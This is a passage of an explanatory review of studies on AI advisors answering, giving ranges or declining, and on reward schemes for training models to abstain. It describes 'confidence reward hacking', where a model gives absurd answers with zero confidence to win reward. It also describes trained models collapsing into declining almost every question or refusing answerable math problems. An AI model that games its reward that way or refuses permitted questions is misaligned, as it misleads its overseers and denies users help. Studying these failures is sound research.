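An advisor that declines to answer leaves the person free to decline too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied whether people still decline when an AI always gives an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash, the language model they used, almost always got them wrong. Everyone could leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

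In the first experiment, people without AI did this for 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The later experiments added payments. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the third study, which showed a reminder of these payments with every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

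| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, the average person with payments would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

People who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have dropped answers that they knew or could have worked out. Yet they were more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence. Among people without payments, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Among people with payments, it was 38 without the AI and 74 with it.

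Those confidence ratings help explain why so few people declined. When gains and losses are equal, the threshold for answering under Chow's rule is 50%, so people who felt 74% sure were following the rule reasonably well, but the probability they used was badly wrong.

The payments did make people more careful. In the third study, they asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having the AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but they found no sign of this. The payments had a modest effect and the AI a large one. In a final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do at the top of many search results. Without payments, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they had no AI.

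These experiments used deliberately wrong advice, so they can't show how a mostly accurate chatbot affects people's caution. Only a few cents were at stake, and participants had no practical need for the answers. The questions had right and wrong answers and didn't ask for estimates. The most important limitation for an advisor's designers is that the AI never declined to answer. People without AI often admitted that they didn't know, but people whose AI has just declined may behave differently, as the clinicians did.

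Even so, the experiments weaken the argument that an advisor should always give a number because people who don't get one will guess anyway. Many people didn't guess until a machine gave them an answer to repeat. The argument still holds for someone who has to act, like the contractor who must decide how much money to set aside.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisors

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguishes uncertainty in the advice from a lack of confidence in the advisor. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between two advisors. They rated advisors who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but did not mark advisors down for giving a range, stating a probability or saying that one outcome was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's summary, *Why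 Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, notes one exception to this tolerance of uncertain advice, which is that people disliked it when a confident-sounding advisor added "probably".

Whether people accept an advisor's uncertainty can therefore depend on how the advisor expresses it. An advisor that says "I'm not sure, but perhaps $1,000,000" sounds weak, while one that says "There is a 90% chance that the job will cost between $640,000 and $1,360,000" sounds as if it knows how uncertain its estimate is.

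These were mostly judgments of the advice and the advisor, which are closer to trust than to agreement. In a second set of experiments, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) directly measured agreement with numerical forecasts. In 12 studies, 17,615 people forecast quantities such as the total points in a football game or the number of deaths from COVID-19 by a future date. They then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human advisor. Some saw only the guess, for example 45 points, while others also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, people then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the advisor's, and they earned money for accuracy.

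In all but one of the 12 studies, people chose or moved toward the advisor's forecast more when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. In two of the studies, people could revise their forecasts freely, and the researchers measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advisor's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who starts at 35 points, sees 45 and ends at 40 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

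A range made people more willing to follow an advisor, and this effect did not depend on whether it was a 75% or a 95% range, whether people knew the advisor's past record, or whether the advice was good. The range therefore did not help people tell which advisors to follow. Greater willingness to follow advice improves people's decisions only if the advice is better than their own guess.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use a range to check their own guesses. Someone who has guessed 20 points for a game sees that this is outside a range of 30 to 60 and follows the advice instead. This works well if the range reflects the real uncertainty. Their ranges came from past data, betting odds or published models, but language models' ranges have usually been much too narrow. If a chatbot gave 43 to 47 points for the same game, a sensible guess of 38 would look like a mistake, and the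 person might abandon it.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices after seeing an AI's estimate. Some also saw ranges that explained how far features such as floor area would have to change to alter the AI's estimate. These people came closer to the true prices than people who saw no explanation, and in a later task they let the AI decide more often. But the ranges did not do significantly better than other kinds of explanation, and no one saw a range around the price itself.

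### The appeal of a narrow range

People who accept a range may still reject a wide one. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates of differing precision. In one case, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The researchers told them that the right answer was 159 and asked which estimate was better. About 90% chose 140 to 150, even though only the wider range contained the answer.

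Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness. They measured the error of a range as the distance from its middle to the truth, divided by its width. If the true value is 159, a range of 120 to 140 has an error of about 1.5, and a range of 130 to 132 has an error of 14, because its middle is about as far from the truth but it is only a tenth as wide. People prefer ranges with a small error on this scale, but they also prefer narrow ranges.

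The interval score, on which lower is better, partly supports the 90% of people who preferred the narrow estimate. If both estimates are 90% ranges, the narrow one scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and the wide one scores 250. If both are 95% ranges, the penalty for a miss doubles, so the narrow one scores 370 and the wide one still scores 250. People's preference is therefore reasonable for rough estimates but poor for ranges that are meant to be nearly certain.

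The preference may also affect the people who give estimates. In a follow-up, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. A typical participant's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Other participants, asked only for the sort of estimate they would give a friend, gave ranges of about the same width. Asking for 95% confidence thus hardly changed people's ranges, just as asking for more confidence hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's in FermiEval.

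Yaniv and Foster think people answer this way because listeners reward informative estimates. A listener can tell immediately whether an estimate is informative, but may not learn until much later whether it was right. A company that asks users to rate its chatbot's answers as soon as they receive them creates the same incentive.

People still gave wider ranges when their errors were larger, with a correlation of about 0.76 between width and error for the 95% ranges. Someone who says "between 1920 and 1930" is likely to be off by up to a couple of decades, but unlikely to be off by a century. Listeners used to such ranges may read any range as a rough guide to the size of the error, and could then find a true 95% range needlessly vague and discount it.

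Sometimes people know so little that any honest range would be too wide to be useful. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) describes this as a conflict between two standards. An answer should be precise enough to be worth giving, and the person giving it should be reasonably confident in it. People in the study who faced this conflict often gave a precise answer that they had little confidence in. They could avoid the conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available. An advisor that must always answer doesn't have that option.

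### Labels on a chatbot's answer

Developers can also put a confidence label beside an answer without changing its wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, the acceleration of a block, or the usual dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it had either no label or one of several, such as "high confidence", "30%" or a row of sources.

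The confidence labels had small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 on average, and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a gap no larger than that between the labels, even though the wrong answer about labetalol gave five times the correct dose. People trusted the drug answers less than the others, whatever the label. Of all the labels, they trusted percentages least.

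After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large effect. Trust fell most when a confident answer turned out to be wrong. An overconfident advisor can therefore look better than a cautious one until someone checks its answers.

The experiment measured ratings, not agreement or decisions, and participants did not have to act on the dose. The labels were also as likely to be high on wrong answers as on right ones, so people had no way to use them well. Some of the eight chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right. Others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the system had already checked its work, which would give them no reason to check again. Several switched between readings mid-interview.

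### Putting the hedge in the right place

In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared confident chatbot answers with ones hedged by phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that users had less confidence in the hedged answers and accepted them less often. That fits the low ratings for advisors who were "not sure". But less agreement is an improvement only if people mainly reject the wrong answers.

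Poelitz and colleagues tested whether they do. They recorded games in which a person described puzzle pieces to an AI that had to pick and place them, then showed the recordings to 210 people. In most versions, these viewers couldn't see which piece the AI had placed, so they had to decide from its message whether to accept the move. The table shows how often they accepted.

| The AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
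|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Fuller description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Fuller description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Fuller description, with hedges where the model was most uncertain | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped a good deal, even without mentioning uncertainty, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. A quantitative advisor could similarly state its inputs. If it wrote "1,000 mg, for a patient of 50 kg or more", a nurse with a lighter patient could see that the dose was based on the wrong weight.

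The researchers placed the hedges in the third row by looking up which moves were wrong, which no real system can do. The hedges in the last row were based on the model's own uncertainty, which was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves. They made people less likely to agree with right and wrong moves alike, and did not improve decisions. Only 36% of the moves were right. In 100 such moves, people would correctly accept or question about 56 with the description alone and about 54 with the model's own hedges added.

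The model was GPT-4.1, which is now old, and people were judging recordings of a puzzle with right and wrong moves. A model with a better sense of its errors would hedge more on the answers it got wrong. But a developer still has to check that caveats appear mostly on bad answers, because adding them may do harm.

### Learning to read an advisor's confidence

People who use the same advisor repeatedly may learn how well its stated confidence predicts whether it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds of practice. In each round, an AI said which color was most common among moving dots and stated its confidence. People judged whether the AI was right and then found out. The colors were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

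The researchers varied how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. For one group, the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. For others, it was too high or too low, and for the last group the relationship was reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly.

| AI's confidence | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
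| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Backwards | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost perfectly for an advisor's overconfidence within a few minutes. They had more trouble when its confidence was reversed, so that higher confidence meant a less accurate answer, and 44% of the people in that group never learned to correct for it.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that a person gives it of being right, then

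ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both change after each round, in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so the person's interpretation depends only on b. People started with b at about 0.6, so they interpreted "50%" as about 65%. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, and they interpreted "50%" as about 13%. With the underconfident AI, b rose to 2.5, and they interpreted it as about 92%.

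In effect, people were recalibrating the AI in their heads. Like recalibration by a developer, this can correct the size of the stated numbers but can't improve a poor ranking. The ranking here was excellent. Someone who used the stated confidence perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, far more often than most language models' confidence would allow.

Participants in the experiment also got immediate feedback. A contractor who gets a bill after every job might learn to widen an advisor's ranges. An investor who asks about revenue in ten years will get feedback too late to learn this, and a parent who asks about one dose has no later question to apply it to. Even frequent users may have to relearn how much to adjust when the company replaces the model. The experiment tested right-or-wrong judgments, so it's still unclear whether people can learn to widen a range of dollars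 or degrees as readily as they learned to discount a percentage.

### What each position can claim

The strongest evidence for always giving a number comes from numerical tasks. Gaertig and Simmons found that participants didn't penalize advisors for giving ranges and were, if anything, more willing to follow their advice. Fear of putting users off is therefore a poor reason to omit a range. But all of those ranges were based on real data. When an advisor has little evidence, its range may persuade people without good reason, and the results from the Serengeti photographs suggest that adding a weak guess to an admission of uncertainty can be worse than the admission alone.

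Supporters of selective prediction can point out that people did better in both experiments when the system withheld its unreliable predictions than when it showed them. But when they set the threshold for declining, they need to account for how the deferral message affects clinicians. Suppose that all wrong treatment decisions are equally bad, the clinician's time doesn't matter, and clinicians follow any prediction they see. Clinicians without AI were wrong 38% of the time, so Chow's rule would have the system answer when it is at least 62% sure. Clinicians who had just read a deferral message were wrong 45% of the time, which lowers the threshold to 55%. Developers can measure this second error rate only by testing people who have seen the message.

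Users may not value what the method guarantees when ranges are set by past errors. Many people might prefer a chatbot whose ranges are a tenth as wide to one whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time, at least until they noticed how often the first one missed. If users would ignore a 99% range, a developer could offer a narrower one with a lower stated probability, such as 80%, since 75% ranges persuaded people as well as 95% ranges did.

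The film questions give some support to refusing outside a validated domain, because answers from a system that had no basis for them made people stop admitting that they didn't know either. The clinicians' missed treatments suggest that a refusal should make clear what the missing number means. A laboratory result of "greater than 500" does this, but "The model defers to you" leaves the reader to work it out.

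None of these experiments directly tested whether an advisor should give a number or decline to. Researchers could ask contractors to set a reserve for jobs that an advisor knows little about, and give each contractor a point estimate, a range, a refusal without a reason or a refusal with one. They could then compare the reserves with the final bills and add up what each kind of reply cost.

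## Training a model to widen its range or decline

A language model learns whether to answer or decline partly from how its developers score its replies, and most scoring methods in use reward guessing. Researchers have tried several alternatives since 2023. Some teach a model to decline questions it would get wrong, but others have taught models to decline nearly every question.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

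*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Nine of the ten widely used language model tests the paper reviews grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower there than a passable answer with made-up details.

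In their view, a separate test for made-up answers doesn't remove this incentive as long as developers compete on the main tests. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, adds that the habit of guessing can spread when developers also use such a test for training. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on school math problems made models more likely to try to use software tools that weren't available, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar thinks this happened because the models had learned to always produce an answer.

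Some wrong answers originate in the first stage of training, when models learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this.

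Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × k

from answering. This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner therefore sets

k = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90% requires 9. This is Chow's rule, with the penalty chosen to give the threshold the examiner wants.

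Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include the threshold. Otherwise, a bold model will do best under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty, so no test can show which is better. Given the threshold, a single model could do best at every level by adjusting its caution. But models don't necessarily adjust when asked, as Kumaran and colleagues found with GPT-4o, so a model may need training before including the threshold has much effect.

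### What to reward instead

*R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early method in which developers find the training questions a model can't answer correctly, then train it to express uncertainty on them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method for comparison. They sampled 256 replies to each question, and if none was right, they made "I don't know" the correct answer. These labels can become outdated during training because they are based on which questions the model could answer beforehand.

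Wei and colleagues' own method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", and both score −1, training doesn't favor either over the other. Wei and colleagues scored right answers +1, wrong answers −1 and declining 0, so training favors declining over giving a wrong answer.

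These rewards make answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If its probability of being right is p, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for answering and zero for declining. If declining instead earns r, answering is worthwhile when p is above (1 + r)/2.

Wei and colleagues tried several values of r on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model answered factual questions from the CRAG set and could read retrieved documents first. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula, and some percentages are calculated from others.

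| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A reward of 0 for declining more than halved the wrong answers while the share of right answers rose. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but they judged the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives declining a value of 0. If each declined question were worth half a point, the model in the last row would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

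Developers can also leave the threshold open and reward honest confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a probability q that the answer was right. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared penalty that de Finetti used:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, which makes the expected reward p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

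The point for a correct answer is essential. Without it, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.21 on average, while a model that deliberately gave an absurd answer with 0% confidence would score 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this strategy confidence reward hacking and report that it can occur in training on ordinary datasets when the reward allows it. The point doesn't fix every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, the honest model would average about −0.31 even with the point, so the absurd answer would still score higher.

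Tan and colleagues also connect this kind of reward to the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Stating a confidence of c is in effect taking the exam at every threshold at once, answering wherever the threshold is below c and declining wherever it is above. If the score at each threshold t is weighted by 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² in total and a wrong one earns −c², which is the reward Damani and colleagues used. These weights are largest at low thresholds, but the developer of a dose calculator could put more weight on thresholds above 95%, and the model would still do best by stating its confidence honestly.

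Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions were missing facts needed to answer them. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, it was right 62.1% of the time and the gap shrank to 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points with the plain reward and 21 with the new one. Even with that improvement, an advisor whose confidence is typically 21 points off can't reliably apply a 90% threshold.

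### An attempt to adjust the push

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *TIAR* that a reward of 0 for declining treats easy and hard questions alike. Their method calculates p̂, the share of the model's attempts at a question that were right, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for each reply that declined. Suppose the model attempts a question in four of its eight replies. If one attempt is right, each reply that declined gets a bonus of 0.5. If three are right, each loses 0.5.

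If two are right, the adjustment is zero, so the break-even point is still 50%. *TIAR* strengthens the push toward declining below that point and toward answering above it, but doesn't move the point. A developer who wants a 90% threshold has to change the rewards themselves. Pan and colleagues describe one such method, by Wu and colleagues, in which the user sets a threshold t and the reward for declining is 2t − 1. Answering then has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than 2t − 1, that is, when p is greater than t.

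The gains from *TIAR* were small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. The adjusted Llama scored better than the version with plain +1, 0 and −1 rewards on 17 of 31 sets of questions, using a measure that counts both missed and unnecessary refusals. Each result comes from a single training run, and an adjustment about a third as strong made the model worse than no adjustment.

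### A reward for numerical ranges

All of these rewards need a grader who can mark an answer right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of an error. For numerical answers, developers could instead use the interval score, on which lower is better, and add a fixed penalty for declining.

Suppose that a model's honest uncertainty about a cost is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s. Its best 90% range extends 1.645s either side of the middle, so the width is 3.29s. The true cost falls outside the range 10% of the time, and the charge for these misses averages 0.84s. The expected score is therefore

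3.29s + 0.84s ≈ 4.13s

If declining costs a fixed charge c, the model should give a range when 4.13s is less than c, and decline when

s > c/4.13

With a charge of $100,000, for example, the model should decline when s is above about $24,200, which corresponds to a 90% range about $80,000 wide. Developers can choose the charge by asking users how wide a range can be before it becomes useless and multiplying that width by about 1.25.

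The same reward discourages bluffing. Suppose that s is really $50,000. The table shows what the model can expect from three replies.

| Reply | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| A range suited to an s of $10,000 | About $545,000 |
| An honest 90% range | About $206,000 |
| Declining | $100,000 |

A fixed dollar penalty for declining would make the model decline too often on large projects and too rarely on small ones. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of models' numerical forecasts, avoids a similar problem by applying the interval score to the logarithms of the numbers, so that errors are measured relative to the size of the quantity. On that scale, a penalty of 0.5 would make the model decline when its typical error was above about 12%, whether the job cost $20,000 or $2 million.

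This illustrates how such a reward would work, but no published study appears to have trained a language model on an interval score with a penalty for declining. *QuantSightBench* and *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasts, use the interval score only to grade models.

Several studies have come close to training a model to widen its range or decline. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) gives a model a larger reward the closer its number is to the truth. During training, a second component called the critic learns to predict this reward, and its prediction later serves as a measure of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) bases the reward on the whole distribution of a model's repeated answers. In its tests, the spread of these answers followed the size of the errors more closely than under the other training methods tested. Neither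 reward includes a score for declining to answer.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to give probabilities under five different rewards. A reply without a valid forecast scored at least as badly as the worst possible forecast, so the model had nothing to gain by declining.

### Models that stop answering

A penalty for wrong answers that would make an ideal forecaster careful can lead a model in training to decline every question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −9 and declining scores 0, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The model has a 98% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 62% chance on the rest. If it answers everything, its average score is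 −1. If it declines everything, it scores 0. The best policy is to answer only the first half, which gives an average of 0.4 across all the questions.

Training may never produce a model that declines the hard questions and still answers the easy ones. Early in training, wrong answers to the hard questions push the model toward declining. If it uses the same limited internal signal to decide whether to answer every question, it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones. If a is the chance that it answers a question, the training signal for that choice is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50%, about 0.01 when a is 1%, and about 0.0001 when a is 0.01%. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets almost no training signal to answer more often.

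Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and might expect it to pull the model back. Che and colleagues prove that in the penalty's usual form, this pull contains the same factor as the reward signal, so both fade together. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −1 toward 0, which looks like progress to anyone watching the training.

The researchers confirmed this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The training mix included enough hard questions that answering everything lost points. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it still knew the answers to. When they switched off only the reward signal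 from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. All three repetitions gave these results.

A larger version of the model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered after about 6,000 steps, but its average chance of answering the 500 questions reached only 65%. The researchers ran this test once.

An earlier experiment fits the theory. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and various rewards for declining. The table shows how often the trained models declined.

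| Reward for declining | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions, so answering everything would have earned it −0.06 on average. That is less than the reward for declining in the last two rows, where Granite mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen was right on 67.5%, which would have earned it 0.35, more than any of the rewards for declining, and it never collapsed. Two models and about 100 test questions are thin evidence, but developers can easily make this comparison before training. A stricter threshold makes the problem more likely. At a threshold of 90%, the risk exists for any mix of questions that the model gets right less than 90% of the time.

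Granite almost never declined open-ended math problems before training, so Jha and colleagues had hardly any refusals to reward, and it never declined afterwards. To fix this, they first trained it on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the problems, but the share it got right fell from 46% to 35%.

The size of the penalty may also stop affecting the training signal. Many training methods, including Wei and colleagues', calculate this signal by dividing each reply's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group has seven refusals and one wrong answer with a penalty of 9, the wrong answer is 7.88 below the average and the standard deviation is 2.98, so its signal is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the distance is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the signal is again −2.65. A single right answer among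 seven refusals gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, answering has a positive expected signal whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, so the threshold for answering falls from the intended 90% to 50%.

These results may not apply to every reward for declining. Che and colleagues chose their training questions to meet the conditions for collapse, tested one family of models, and made each model choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. They didn't test freely worded refusals. They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse because their penalty was only 1 and because retrieved documents raised the expected reward for answering.

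Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. It declines only in use, when its confidence is too low. Their reward resembles the one from Damani and colleagues but gives two points for a right answer instead of one. The extra point matters on hard questions, where raising the chance of being right from zero to 10% adds 0.11 to the expected reward, compared with only 0.01 in the original version. With this reward, the small model's answer rate rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the same mix of questions that had made it stop answering before.

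### Caution in the wrong places

A model can also become too cautious without collapsing. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains why this happens in systems that answer from documents. Declining is the easier way to earn a reward, because the model only has to recognize that the evidence is insufficient, whereas answering requires it to accept the evidence and also get the answer right. If the training data contains few difficult questions that the evidence does support, the model drifts toward declining. The paper's remedy is to add irrelevant passages to questions that have enough evidence, so that the model learns to answer even when the evidence is untidy.

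Researchers disagree about whether a model that learns to decline in one subject will decline sensibly in others. *R-Tuning* calls refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. But when Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions and then gave it school math problems, it declined 91% of them and got 2% right, down from 83% right before training. The model had learned to decline, but not to judge which math problems it should decline. Wei and colleagues' own method got 85% of the same problems right and declined 3%.

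*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) is less encouraging about reinforcement learning. It trained small Qwen models on questions about when things happened and found that their ability to decline did not extend easily to other subjects. Reinforcement learning on easy questions about dates helped with hard ones, but training on hard ones didn't help with easy ones.

These results don't directly contradict each other, because school math problems always have answers. A model does well on those problems by not declining, which is a weaker test than telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones in a new subject. Developers who train an advisor on cost estimates therefore can't assume it will decline the right questions about component strength.

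### Setting the threshold after training

If declining is so hard to train, developers could leave it out of training and use selective prediction instead, letting the model answer every question and then withholding answers whose confidence falls below a cutoff. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with three methods that train a model to decline: *R-Tuning*, *TruthRL* and UCPO, a newer method that varies the reward for declining during training.

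The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult. Each trained model answers a fixed share of questions, so the researchers set the confidence cutoff to match that share and then compared the errors. They estimated confidence with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The table gives the average share of answers that were wrong. For the last column, they first trained the model with a plain right-or-wrong reward and then applied the cutoff.

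| Method for comparison | Trained to decline | Original model with a cutoff | Model trained for accuracy, with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Tuning* | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| *TruthRL* | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Applying a cutoff to the original model worked better than two of the three methods but clearly worse than *TruthRL*. Zhang and colleagues attributed *TruthRL*'s advantage to its training, which had taught the models to answer more questions correctly. *TruthRL* was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The original model would have wrongly answered 84% of the questions that *TruthRL* models declined, and 85% of those declined under a cutoff based on whether its repeated answers agreed in meaning.

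After accuracy training removed that advantage, the combination had a slightly lower average error rate than *TruthRL*. Across three versions of *TruthRL* with different rewards for declining, the combination did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average lead over all 27 was 1.5 percentage points. That lead is fragile because nearly all of it came from Qwen3-8B, where the combination was about 5 points better. On the other two models it was slightly worse.

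The stronger argument for a cutoff is that a developer can set a different one for each subject, and change it in a moment, while using the same model. Rewards for declining give the developer less control over how often a model declines. Granite went from never declining to always declining as its reward rose by 0.8. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and questions that Zhang and colleagues tried, changing *TruthRL*'s reward from −0.5 to +0.5 moved the answer rate by less than 5 points. Adding a cutoff to a *TruthRL* model can only make it decline more, because the cutoff can't recover answers the model never gave.

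This approach has drawbacks. Accuracy training often made the models' own signs of confidence less reliable, so the researchers had to refit the classifier. The classifier needs checked answers and access to the model's internal activity, which many companies that build on someone else's model don't have. Comparing repeated answers avoids both requirements but takes more computing for every question. The experiments also covered only short factual answers from models much smaller than the leading ones.

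None of these studies tested the same division of labor on numerical ranges, but it would be simple to set up. A developer could train the model on the interval score alone, correct the widths using past errors, and withhold any range too wide for the person asking. The limit could be $80,000 for a contractor setting a reserve and $20,000 for a homeowner about to sign. Training would include no penalty for declining, so there would be no risk of setting that penalty too low and teaching the model to stop answering.

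A cutoff can stop an advisor from giving a dose, but it can't make the advisor ask for the patient's weight. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to respond to missing information. The researchers had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, write example replies to questions that lacked necessary information. Each reply declines to guess, then asks a clarifying question or names what is missing. The researchers mixed these with about as many answerable questions, so that the model wouldn't learn to favor either response, and then used reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. An advisor could be trained this way to ask for missing facts, with a cutoff still used to withhold weakly supported answers.

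## Auditing when a system answers and when it declines

A developer can train an advisor to ask for a patient's weight and still not know whether it does so once a hospital is using it. Someone has to decide what counts as passing, and then someone has to test the finished product. What the developer has promised is the natural starting point for deciding what counts as passing.

### What developers have promised

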